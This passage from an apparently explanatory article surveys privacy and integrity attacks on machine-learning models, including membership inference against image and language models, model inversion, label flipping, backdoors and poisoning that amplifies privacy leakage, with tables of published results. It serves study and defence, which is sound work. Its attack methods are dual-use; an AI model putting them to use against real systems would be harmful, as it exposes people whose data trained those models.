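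Each of the CIFAR-10 models took about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another takes about 26 hours, and the same models can be used to test every record. A version that needs less computation uses only models that didn't train on the record, so an attacker can prepare them before choosing which record to test. It found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version when the attacker accepted wrongly identifying one in 1,000 non-members as a member. Both versions require detailed knowledge of how the owner trained the target model, according to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026).

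### Confident guesses and average accuracy

The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack identifies as members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, rather than rely on average accuracy.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first gives an attacker useful information.

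The table gives their results for four attacks, including one by Long and colleagues that guesses only about unusual records. The last two columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
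| Unusual records only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest average accuracy but finds far more members than the first two. All the attacks that worked did better on CIFAR-100, where the network classified every training image correctly but only 60% of new ones.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if few people are members. Let π be the prior, the share of candidates who really are members. Then

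P(member, given a positive answer) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose the hospital trained its model on 1,000 of a region's 100,000 patients, so π is 1%. An attack with 2% true positives and 0.1% false positives identifies 20 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 others. A patient it identifies has a 20/119 chance of being a member, or about 17%.

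An attack that found every member at a 5% false-positive rate would do no better, because it would also wrongly flag 4,950 non-members. But if half the candidates were members, as in most published tests, the first attack would be right 95% of the time.

### Careful training and realistic priors

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested the likelihood-ratio attack with prior probabilities of membership of 10% or less. The attacker had to set the threshold using only 256 shadow models, because a real attacker can't see which of the target model's outputs belong to members. The false-positive rate then often missed its intended level, and the share of positive answers that were correct often fell from near-perfect to much lower.

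They also trained the target models with standard measures against overfitting, such as using randomly altered copies of the images. These measures weakened the attack considerably without reducing accuracy. Transfer learning, in which the owner starts from a model already trained on a large public dataset, weakened it further and made the models more accurate. These defences against membership inference have the fewest drawbacks, but they don't guarantee protection.

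An owner can roughly estimate the risk without running an attack by dividing the model's average loss on test records by its average loss on training records. Jebreel and colleagues found that the attack's success closely followed this ratio. A ratio near 1 suggests that the average risk is low, but a few unusual records can still be identifiable as training data. When Carlini and colleagues allowed very few false positives, their CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than their ImageNet models, even though the gap between training and test accuracy was much smaller on CIFAR-10.

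An auditor should repeat the attack several times before deciding which records need protection. Jebreel and colleagues found that the list of records the attack identified most confidently changed a lot from one training run to the next. A ranking of all records by likelihood ratio was more stable.

Hiding the model's scores offers only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use only the predicted label, so a bank that returns just "approved" or "declined" can still reveal information about its training data.

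### Language models and the dispute over dates

Membership inference could also help show whether a developer trained a language model on a particular novel, or on the questions of a test that the model later passed. In these cases the "attacker" may be an author or an auditor.

To test an attack, researchers need texts they know were in the training data and comparable texts that were not. Many developers keep their training data secret, so researchers have often sorted texts by date instead. WikiMIA, a popular test, counts Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Published attacks did well on it, but critics suspected that the attacks were detecting the age of the text.

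Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on the words in the WikiMIA pages, without using a language model. At a 5% false-positive rate, it found 94.7% of the members, and a rule that only looked for dates in the text found 52.3%. The best published attack, which used a language model, found 43.2%. Das and colleagues beat the best published results on eight test sets with methods of this kind.

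Choosing texts from closer dates does not fully solve the problem. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting term from one conference. *SoK* (2024) describes books matched by publication year that a classifier could still tell apart by stock phrases such as "This ebook was transcribed". High scores on such tests are therefore not evidence that a model leaks membership.

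*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using copies of Pythia, a family of open language models, saved partway through training. It counts text used before a copy was saved as members and text scheduled for later as non-members. Because developers shuffle the training text before they start, both groups come from the same mix.

Classifiers given only the words did no better than chance, as expected. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than chance. Their AUROC, the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, was between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had suggested that such attacks fail because a model trains on an enormous number of texts, usually only once each, and because many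 texts outside the training data closely resemble texts in it.

In *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues reported somewhat better results. They ran 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, and matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The two best attacks had an average AUROC of 0.68. One of them simply compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text.

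Most of the success came from curated maths problems added late in training. On ordinary pretraining data, the compression attack averaged only 0.59. Models became easier to attack as they grew to 13 billion parameters, with little further change at 32 billion. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, the AUROC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

The way Shi and colleagues chose the non-members may also have raised the scores. They rejected any candidate that had 20% or more of its 13-word sequences anywhere in the training data. A member can still share many passages with other training texts, and a model will predict those passages easily even if it never trained on that particular copy. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier test set for using a similar filter. Shi and colleagues did check that a word-based classifier scored 0.50, but counting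 words wouldn't reveal this difference in overlap.

None of these attacks on language models relied on large numbers of shadow models, because training even one language model is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, however, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack.

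After one pass through a training set of the usual size, the AUROC stayed below 0.7, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. Repeating the training data had a clearer effect, raising the AUROC from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from random guessing. If only 1% of the candidates had been in the training data, guesses of the same quality would have been right about 2% of the time.

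Dataset inference, which *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) describes, combines weak evidence from many texts to test whether a developer trained on a whole collection. Suppose membership raises a text's score by only 0.05 standard deviations. That is too little to classify a single article, but a publisher who compares 10,000 published articles with 10,000 similar unpublished ones would see a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. If the two groups also differ in date, the effect of that difference on the scores adds up in the same way and could be mistaken for membership.

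### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy, which limits how far an attacker can get by changing a few labels, also limits membership inference. In the definition, let one training set contain the record and the other not, and let S be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". The definition then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. If we ignore δ, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate can find at most 0.27% of the members at ε = 1. In the hospital example, a positive answer could raise the probability of membership from 1% to at most 2.7%.

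The limit quickly becomes useless as ε grows. At ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the limit at the same false-positive rate is far above 100%. Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. Actual leakage may be much lower than the limit, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it too, for example by planting artificial records in the training data and trying to detect them.

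The guarantee also applies to single records, so it is weaker for a person who has several. If a customer has 20 payments in the data and ε is 0.1 for each, the factor for the customer is e², or about 7.4, compared with about 1.1 for one payment.

Jebreel and colleagues regard ε of at most 1 as meaningful protection, but say that this level inevitably makes models less accurate and requires much more computation. A hospital whose patient list is itself secret may reasonably accept those drawbacks, while a bank that trains on all its customers has less to gain from the protection.

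### Searching for a face

In model inversion, the attacker starts with a class instead of a record. For example, a company might use a face-recognition model in which each employee is one class. The attacker searches for a picture that the model confidently assigns to a certain employee:

choose x to minimise −ln P(y | x) + λ × (how unrealistic x looks)

Here y is the employee, P(y | x) is the probability the model gives that employee for picture x, and λ sets how much realism matters. The first term is the ordinary loss, so the attacker can follow its gradient with respect to the pixels, as in an adversarial input attack. The second term is needed because the attacker can easily get a low loss with a meaningless picture, as Salvatore and colleagues did with random noise.

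Research on model inversion began in 2014, when Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from details such as age and genetic markers. An attacker who knows the dose and the other details can guess a genetic marker by trying each possible value and seeing which best explains the dose, taking into account how common each value is.

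In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied model inversion to face recognition. According to *SoK* (2025), their method, MI-Face, uses the same kind of calculation as training but adjusts the image instead of the model's parameters.

Searching pixel by pixel usually gives unrealistic pictures with large modern networks. Newer attacks therefore use a generator, G, a network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic face. The attacker can train it on public photographs of other people, or use one that someone else has trained. The search is then for the best z:

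choose z to minimise −ln P(y | G(z)) + λ × (how unusual z is)

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why model inversion works better with a generator in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. The gradient is very noisy, and the generator filters out changes that would not lead to another realistic face.

In one common attack, called PPA, the attacker generates many random faces and keeps those the model scores highest for the target person. The attacker then uses the gradient to adjust these faces so they score higher, and keeps the ones whose scores stay high after small random alterations.

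The strongest attackers have the model's parameters, but inversion is also possible from outputs alone, so keeping the parameters secret is not a complete defence. According to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), generators can make attacks without the parameters as good as attacks with them, or better.

### How often the picture shows the right person

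Researchers usually test a reconstructed face with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model, and count the attack as a success if this classifier identifies the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that this test greatly exaggerates the danger.

A reconstruction can be an adversarial input that gets a high score without resembling the person, and it may fool the second classifier too. Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not show the right person, and the second classifier still accepted 89% of them, compared with 0.94% of ordinary photographs of strangers with randomly assigned names.

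They then asked Gemini 2.0, a Google model that can examine images, whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. With real photographs, Gemini's answer was yes for 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of non-matching ones. The table compares the two tests for five of the 27 set-ups they studied.

| Attack | Private photographs | Public images used for the generator | Success by the usual test | Success according to Gemini |
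|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | General face photographs | 86.8% | 30.3% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | General face photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Portraits from works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | General face photographs | 63.1% | 55.3% |

The attack that used art portraits probably recovered nothing, since its 1.6% success rate is below the rate at which Gemini mistook strangers for the target. In the last two rows, success was 25 points higher when the attacker's public data came from the same collection as the private photographs.

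No attack reached 80% when scored with Gemini. The attacks still put the people in the photographs at risk, because producing a likeness of one person in three could be enough to identify many of them.

### A record, an average or a fact about the population

Even a convincing reconstruction usually shows what is typical of a class, not a specific training record. According to Vassilev and colleagues, inversion produces class representatives that resemble the training images but can't directly reconstruct those images. Inverting the "fraud" class of the bank's model would at best produce a typical fraud, which identifies no customer. But in face recognition each class is one person, so even an average of that person's photographs is private.

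Some of what the attacker learns may come from a general medical fact rather than any one patient's record. Suppose 30% of all patients carry a genetic marker, but 80% of those on a low dose of warfarin do. An attacker who knows that a patient takes a low dose can guess that the patient has the marker and be right 80% of the time. The guess is equally accurate for patients whose records were never in the training data, because it relies on a relationship between dose and marker that the model has learned correctly.

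Researchers can measure how much the training records themselves reveal by running the attack on people who were in the training data and on similar people who were not. If it guesses the marker correctly for 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, only the ten-point difference comes from being in the data. Differential privacy limits that difference but doesn't prevent the 80% accuracy, because preventing it would make the model medically useless.

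For the same reason, differential privacy is an awkward defence for face recognition. It can hide whether a particular photograph of an employee was in the training data, but if it hid everything about how the employee looks, the model couldn't recognise them.

An attacker can sometimes recover actual records. In federated learning, each participant may send the server a gradient calculated from its own data. For the simple fraud formula, the gradient of one record's loss is (p − y) × x for the weights and p − y for the constant b. An attacker who sees both can divide the first by the second to get x, which contains every feature of the payment, and can tell the label from the sign of p − y. Averaging the gradients of many records makes this much harder.

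Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks that reconstruct training records from a trained network. One assumes the attacker already has every training record except the one being reconstructed. Another needs the network's parameters and at first worked only for networks with two classes.

Recovering many individual records would be much worse than recovering one, but the usual measures may not show the difference. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) gives the example of two attacks whose pictures all match real training images. Both have the same average accuracy, even if one recovers many different images and the other only a few.

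### Defences against inversion and what they cost

*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares eight training methods meant to prevent inversion. The table shows some of its results for PPA attacks on a network that recognises the 530 people in FaceScrub. The last column gives the network's average confidence, from 0 to 1, when it assigned a stranger's face to one of those people.

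| Training method | Accuracy on real photographs | Attack success by the usual test | Confidence on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.39% | 85.93% | 0.42 |
| Erasing random parts of the photographs | 90.60% | 23.33% | 0.88 |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 16.00% | 0.90 |
| Transfer learning | 91.71% | 25.89% | 0.48 |
| Mixup | 94.64% | 10.93% | 0.27 |

Negative label smoothing trains the network to be even more certain of the labelled person than an ordinary label would. Mixup blends pairs of photographs and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% one person and 30% another is labelled with both names in those proportions. Blending the pictures seems essential, since softening only the labels gave no protection.

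Random erasing and negative label smoothing defend against model inversion partly by making the network confidently mistake strangers for people it was trained to recognize. The attacker's search starts from strangers' faces and soon finds one that scores almost perfectly as the target, so it stops before it gets close to the target's real face. A company that used such a network at its entrance might mistake a stranger for an employee and let them in.

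This protection may also be easy to remove. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a defended network's outputs to make its predictions less certain, attack success rose from under 30% to 84%, while the predicted names stayed the same. The network evidently still contained the information about the faces, and an attacker with a copy of the network could do the same rescaling.

Mixup looks better. It lowers accuracy by only 1.75 points and makes the network less confident about unfamiliar inputs than ordinary training does. It had the lowest attack success in seven of eight set-ups. But it makes the network somewhat easier to fool with altered inputs. Under very small changes, accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 84.7% after ordinary training.

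There are two reasons to be cautious about Mixup. First, Zhang and colleagues measured success with a second classifier, the test that Ho and colleagues criticise, although the reconstructions also moved further from the real photographs by another measure. Second, Zhang and colleagues used two existing attacks, neither designed to defeat Mixup. The attacker had weaker gradients than usual, as was the case with many defences against adversarial inputs that later failed.

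### Attribute inference and memorised text

Several other attacks reveal information about training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) distinguishes membership inference from attribute inference, which fills in part of a record, and from data extraction, which recovers a whole record.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns | Who may be harmed |
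|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record and the model's output for it | Whether the record was in the training data | People whose presence in the data is sensitive |
| Model inversion | A class or a name, plus the model's parameters or many outputs | Typical features of that class | The person, if the class is one person |
| Attribute inference | Most of a record and the model's output for it | A missing feature | The person described, sometimes even if their record was not in the data |
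| Extraction of text | Access to a language model, perhaps with the opening words of a document | Passages from the training text | People the text describes, or its owner |

The warfarin study was attribute inference as well as inversion, because the attacker already knew most of the patient's record. Researchers also use "model inversion" to mean recovering an input from the list of numbers that a model has turned it into. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) uses the term this way for DNA sequences. Anyone whose sequence is stored in that form is at risk, whether or not the model trained on it.

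In property inference, the attacker learns a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of a bank's customers who belong to a certain group. Vassilev and colleagues say that differential privacy offers little protection here because the attacker isn't asking about a single record.

Extraction requires a language model to reproduce text that it has memorised. Researchers typically test for this by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it continues word for word. Hayes and colleagues ran this test on the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified as members, using the first 50 tokens of each to prompt the model for the next 50. Even for the text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the right continuation. A developer who checks only for copied passages can therefore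 miss texts whose membership an attacker could detect.

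## Telling the four attacks apart

Each attack leaves evidence in a different place, so an investigator needs to know which one to look for. The table compares the four attacks in their simplest forms.

| Attack | What the attacker manipulates | What the attacker learns | When they act | Access needed | Property harmed | How long the effect lasts | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
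| Label flipping | Training labels | Nothing | Before or during training | Stored labels, or the process that creates them | Integrity if targeted, availability if indiscriminate | Until the owner corrects the labels and retrains | Labels, the log of changes, differences between model versions |
| Adversarial input | An input to a finished model | Nothing about the training data | While the model is in use | An input, plus queries, a surrogate or a copy of the model | Integrity | One decision, though the same input may work again | Logged inputs |
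| Membership inference | Nothing | Whether a given record was in the training data | After training | The record, plus the model's outputs or a copy of the model | Privacy | Permanent | Query logs, if the attacker used the owner's system |
| Model inversion | Nothing | Typical features of a class, such as one person's face | After training | Many outputs, or the model's parameters | Privacy | Permanent | Query logs, if the attacker used the owner's system |

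The privacy attacks are permanent because the owner can withdraw a model but can't make anyone forget what they learned from it.

### The NIST classification

In the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by its stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from full (white-box) to very limited (black-box), but it doesn't identify the attack, since people at either extreme can attempt any of the four.

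An attacker has one of three goals. An integrity violation makes the model give answers that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. This includes cases where the model answers promptly but is wrong too often to be useful. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information.

Five of the six capabilities are query access and control of the training data, the model, its inputs and its source code. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, since the attacker can add or alter training records but can't choose their labels. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning.

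The clerk in the bank's disputes department, by contrast, can change labels but not payments. Reviewers can catch the clerk's changes by relabelling a sample of payments from the original evidence, but they may find nothing wrong with clean-label poison because its labels can all be correct. Comparing stored payments with earlier copies would reveal altered payments, but not a new payment that the attacker made to poison the data.

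Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning under the label limit, where the attacker does not control labels, because an attacker who does can insert several mislabelled examples and the model will learn the wrong answer. This makes changing labels sound too easy an attack, since Gupta and colleagues found that changing most of a group's labels barely affected the smallest model they tested.

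This scheme classifies label flipping as a training-stage attack by someone who controls labels, and adversarial inputs as a deployment-stage attack by someone who controls inputs. Membership inference and model inversion are classified together because both compromise privacy at the deployment stage and usually rely on queries. Vassilev and colleagues separate these two by the attacker's more detailed objective, which is to infer either that data were present or what they contained.

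On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, which is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. The 2025 edition was the first with an index of attacks, as NIST noted at its release. The draft uses "SI systems", short for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition uses "AI systems".

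The draft keeps the hierarchy of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST has announced no change to the label limit or to the four attacks compared here. The draft may change after the comment period, so the March 2025 edition is still the final version.

### Terms with more than one meaning

The taxonomy's glossary limits "label flipping" to attackers who can change only labels, but its main text also uses the term for attackers who create new records with false labels. Creating records requires more access, because someone who can edit a label may not be able to add a record.

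"Reconstruction" is also ambiguous. Vassilev and colleagues list model inversion under data reconstruction, although they say that inversion can't directly recover training records. If an incident report mentions "reconstructed training data", the reader should ask whether the attacker obtained a typical face or an actual training photograph.

"Extraction" can mean recovering training text from a language model or copying the model itself. Both count as privacy attacks in the taxonomy, although other security specialists would more often describe model theft as a loss of confidentiality. Membership inference is also called "tracing" in some earlier work on genetic data.

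### Four incidents

Suppose a bank's model catches 91% of petrol-station frauds in March but only 60% after retraining in April, while its results for other payments stay the same. When the bank runs the same stored payments through both versions, the March model still blocks most of the frauds that the April model approves. The model itself has therefore changed, which rules out altered inputs as the cause. The bank then finds 40 labels that differ from its backup, restores them and retrains from scratch, and the model catches 91% again. This shows that the altered labels caused the drop, but not whether anyone altered them on purpose.

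In another incident, a customer photographs a cheque for €100, and the bank's app reads it as €700. The model's file has the same hash as at its release, and the model still reads the bank's test photographs correctly. The customer's photograph shows faint marks around the first digit, and when the bank erases them from the image, the model reads €100. The unchanged file and the correct reading without the marks suggest an adversarial input, although a backdoor could produce the same result.

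In practice, attackers often alter inputs in cruder ways than this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial system that looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial inputs. The attackers had used simple methods rather than gradients, such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

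Suppose an insurer says a patient's record was used to train a hospital's published model for a rare disease. The insurer already had the record, and it compared the model's output for that record with the outputs of similar models trained without it. This is membership inference, because the insurer learned only that the record was in the training data. Using the model to guess an unknown diagnosis would have been attribute inference, and finding the patient's name in a stolen file would have been an ordinary data breach.

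In the last incident, an outsider uses an employee's name, her company's face-recognition model and public photographs of other people to produce a portrait of her. This is model inversion, because the outsider had no picture of her and her colleagues recognise the portrait. If only the model recognised the portrait, the outsider would have made an adversarial input instead. If the portrait reproduced the background and lighting of her staff photograph, the outsider would probably have recovered an actual training record, which is a more serious leak.

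### Backdoors need two manipulations

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and inputs. The backdoors of Jha and colleagues change only the training labels, but they still need the trigger in the input.

The marks on the cheque might therefore be a trigger. Copying them onto other cheques wouldn't settle the question, even if the model misread those too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy describes, found that a single small pattern can make an ordinary network misclassify most images. Such patterns also worked on networks with other designs.

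A better test is to correct or remove the suspect training records, retrain the model from scratch and submit the same photograph. If the marks no longer work, the false answer probably depended on those records, which suggests a backdoor. But an adversarial input can also stop working after retraining, because the parameters are different. The bank should therefore test several marked cheques and train a second model on the suspect data with new random numbers. If the marks work on that model but not on the one trained on corrected data, the evidence for a backdoor is much stronger.

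This test assumes that the training program is sound. An attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, and retraining with the same program might plant it again.

### Poisoned labels that reveal other people's records

Poisoning can also help an attacker learn about the training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added mislabelled copies of a record to a training set, which made it much easier to tell whether the set also contained the original.

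For example, suppose a model labels an input by a majority vote of its five nearest training records, and an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph of a ship is in the training data. The attacker adds four copies of the photograph, two labelled "ship" and two labelled "truck". They also add a nearly identical picture labelled "truck", which is closer to the photograph than any other training picture except exact copies.

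If the original is in the data, the five nearest records are the original and its four copies, so "ship" wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the nearly identical picture becomes the fifth record and "truck" wins by three to two. The attacker can therefore tell with certainty from a single query whether the original is in the data.

The result is less clear-cut with neural networks, so the attacker adds several copies of the picture with the same wrong label, and the network learns to classify it as a truck. If the correctly labelled original is also in the training data, it conflicts with the copies and greatly changes the network's confidence. Adding correctly labelled copies wouldn't help, because the network would be confident whether or not the original was there.

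Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a ship. Without poisoning, networks trained on the photograph gave "ship" a probability of 99.99% to 100%, and networks trained without it gave 99.98% to 100%. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the training data, the probability was 0.4% to 28.5% for networks also trained on the original and 0% to 2.4% for the others. A probability above 2.4% was therefore strong evidence that the original had been in the training data.

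The researchers tested the likelihood-ratio attack on 250 randomly chosen photographs from each of two image collections. They trained each network on half of the relevant collection. The table shows how mislabelled copies affected the results.

| Measure | Data | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members found, at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10 | 7% | 59% |
| Members found, at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100 | 22% | 69% |
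| False positives, when finding half the members | CIFAR-10 | 24% | 0.05% |
| False positives, when finding half the members | CIFAR-100 | 2.5% | 0.025% |

Reaching 59% required eight copies of each target, or about 0.03% of the training data per target. In the earlier hospital example, 1% of the region's patients were in the training data. If the attack worked as well there as on CIFAR-10, a positive answer would be right 86% of the time with poisoning, compared with 41% without it.

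Poisoning increased the risk most for the records that had been safest. Among the 5% of photographs that were hardest to identify as members, four poisoned copies raised the share identified from 0.1% to 43%. The share was already 73% among the easiest 5%, and it changed little. A patient therefore can't rely on having an ordinary medical record to avoid being identified as a member.

The attacker can also do without shadow models. With 16 copies of each target, a single probability threshold for all photographs found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, the same method did no better than guessing. Avoiding shadow models could matter most when the target model is large, because training them then takes a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues also poisoned 64 sentences in the training text of a language model. To find a secret six-digit number in that text,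 an attacker then needed a median of 230 guesses, down from 9,018.

A check of overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal eight copies. Even when the researchers attacked all 250 photographs at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies, accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. But a search for duplicates should find the copies easily, because they are identical and have the same label. Giving each copy a different wrong label would make them less uniform, but in the tests this worked worse than no poisoning when the attacker allowed few false positives.

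This attack adds records, so it isn't label flipping in the strict sense. A clerk who can change stored labels but not add records could do the same only if the table already contained near-copies of the target.

An attacker who supplies half the training data can weaken the privacy of all the other records at once. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two organisations, such as hospitals, that train a shared model on 12,500 records each. One organisation gave all its records the same label. This raised the share of the other organisation's records that it could identify as training data from 9% to 16%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Cryptography that hides each party's data during training doesn't prevent this, because the dishonest party follows the procedure correctly and only mislabels its own data.

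The researchers also tested a defence that caps each record's loss to limit the influence of outliers. With a moderate cap, adding more than one mislabelled copy made the targeted attack less successful than no poisoning at low false-positive rates, but ordinary membership inference still worked. A much tighter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to guessing and lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Under this cap, however, poisoning could again strengthen the attack, making it up to three times as successful. Differential privacy is more dependable because its guarantee holds for any training data, including poisoned data.

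Poisoning can also help an attacker learn facts about a whole dataset, which is called property inference. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Mahloujifar and colleagues and by Chaudhari and colleagues in which poisoning improved this kind of attack. In Chaudhari and colleagues' work, the attacker recovered the exact share of the training data that belonged to a chosen group.

These combinations don't fit neatly into the NIST taxonomy. For models that classify or predict, its chart links privacy attacks only to query access, although its text describes the work on poisoning and property inference. For generative models, such as chatbots, its index does list backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy.

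### Queries that serve two attacks

A defender often can't tell from queries alone what an attacker wants. Someone who sees only "approved" or "declined" can alter a payment step by step until the answer changes. The size of the change needed is a clue to whether the original payment was in the training data, because a model's answers tend to be harder to change on records it was trained on. The altered payment may also be a usable adversarial input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

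An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate copy of the model, which can help with adversarial inputs, membership inference or inversion. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this copying, because it protects the training data and not the model. In one demonstration in the taxonomy, researchers trained a shadow model of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to get past the real system.

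If the bank finds a burst of suspicious queries, it should therefore check for both kinds of harm. A later payment that closely matches one of the queries suggests evasion. If no such payment appears, that doesn't prove the attacker wanted private information, because they may have given up on evasion or not yet tried it.

### Whether to ask about time

The four basic attacks in the table differ in what the attacker manipulates and what the attacker learns. These two facts are enough to tell them apart only because "training label" and "input to a finished model" already imply whether the attack comes before or after training. In a system that keeps retraining, the same payment can be an input today and a training record next month. Suppose a thief alters a payment and the bank approves it. The payment was an adversarial input if the alteration caused that day's model to make the mistake,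 poisoning if the thief sent it so that next month's model would learn to approve similar payments, and both if both are true.

For models that learn from their own inputs, an investigator therefore needs to ask a third question, which is when the attack happened. This question also helps with attacks that have two steps. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes one manipulation before training and another during use, while in *Truth Serum* the attacker first poisons the data and later extracts information from the model. An investigator who looks at only one of these times will miss evidence of the other step.

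Even three questions don't distinguish every attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, in which someone sends inputs that make a model use far more time and electricity than usual. Like an adversarial input attack, this manipulates an input while the model is in use and reveals nothing about the training data. The harm is different, because the model's answers may be correct but arrive too late.

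To answer the question about time, the bank needs to record when each payment reached the model, which version scored it and which later versions trained on it. Without those records, it may not be able to tell whether an altered payment fooled the model or helped to train it.
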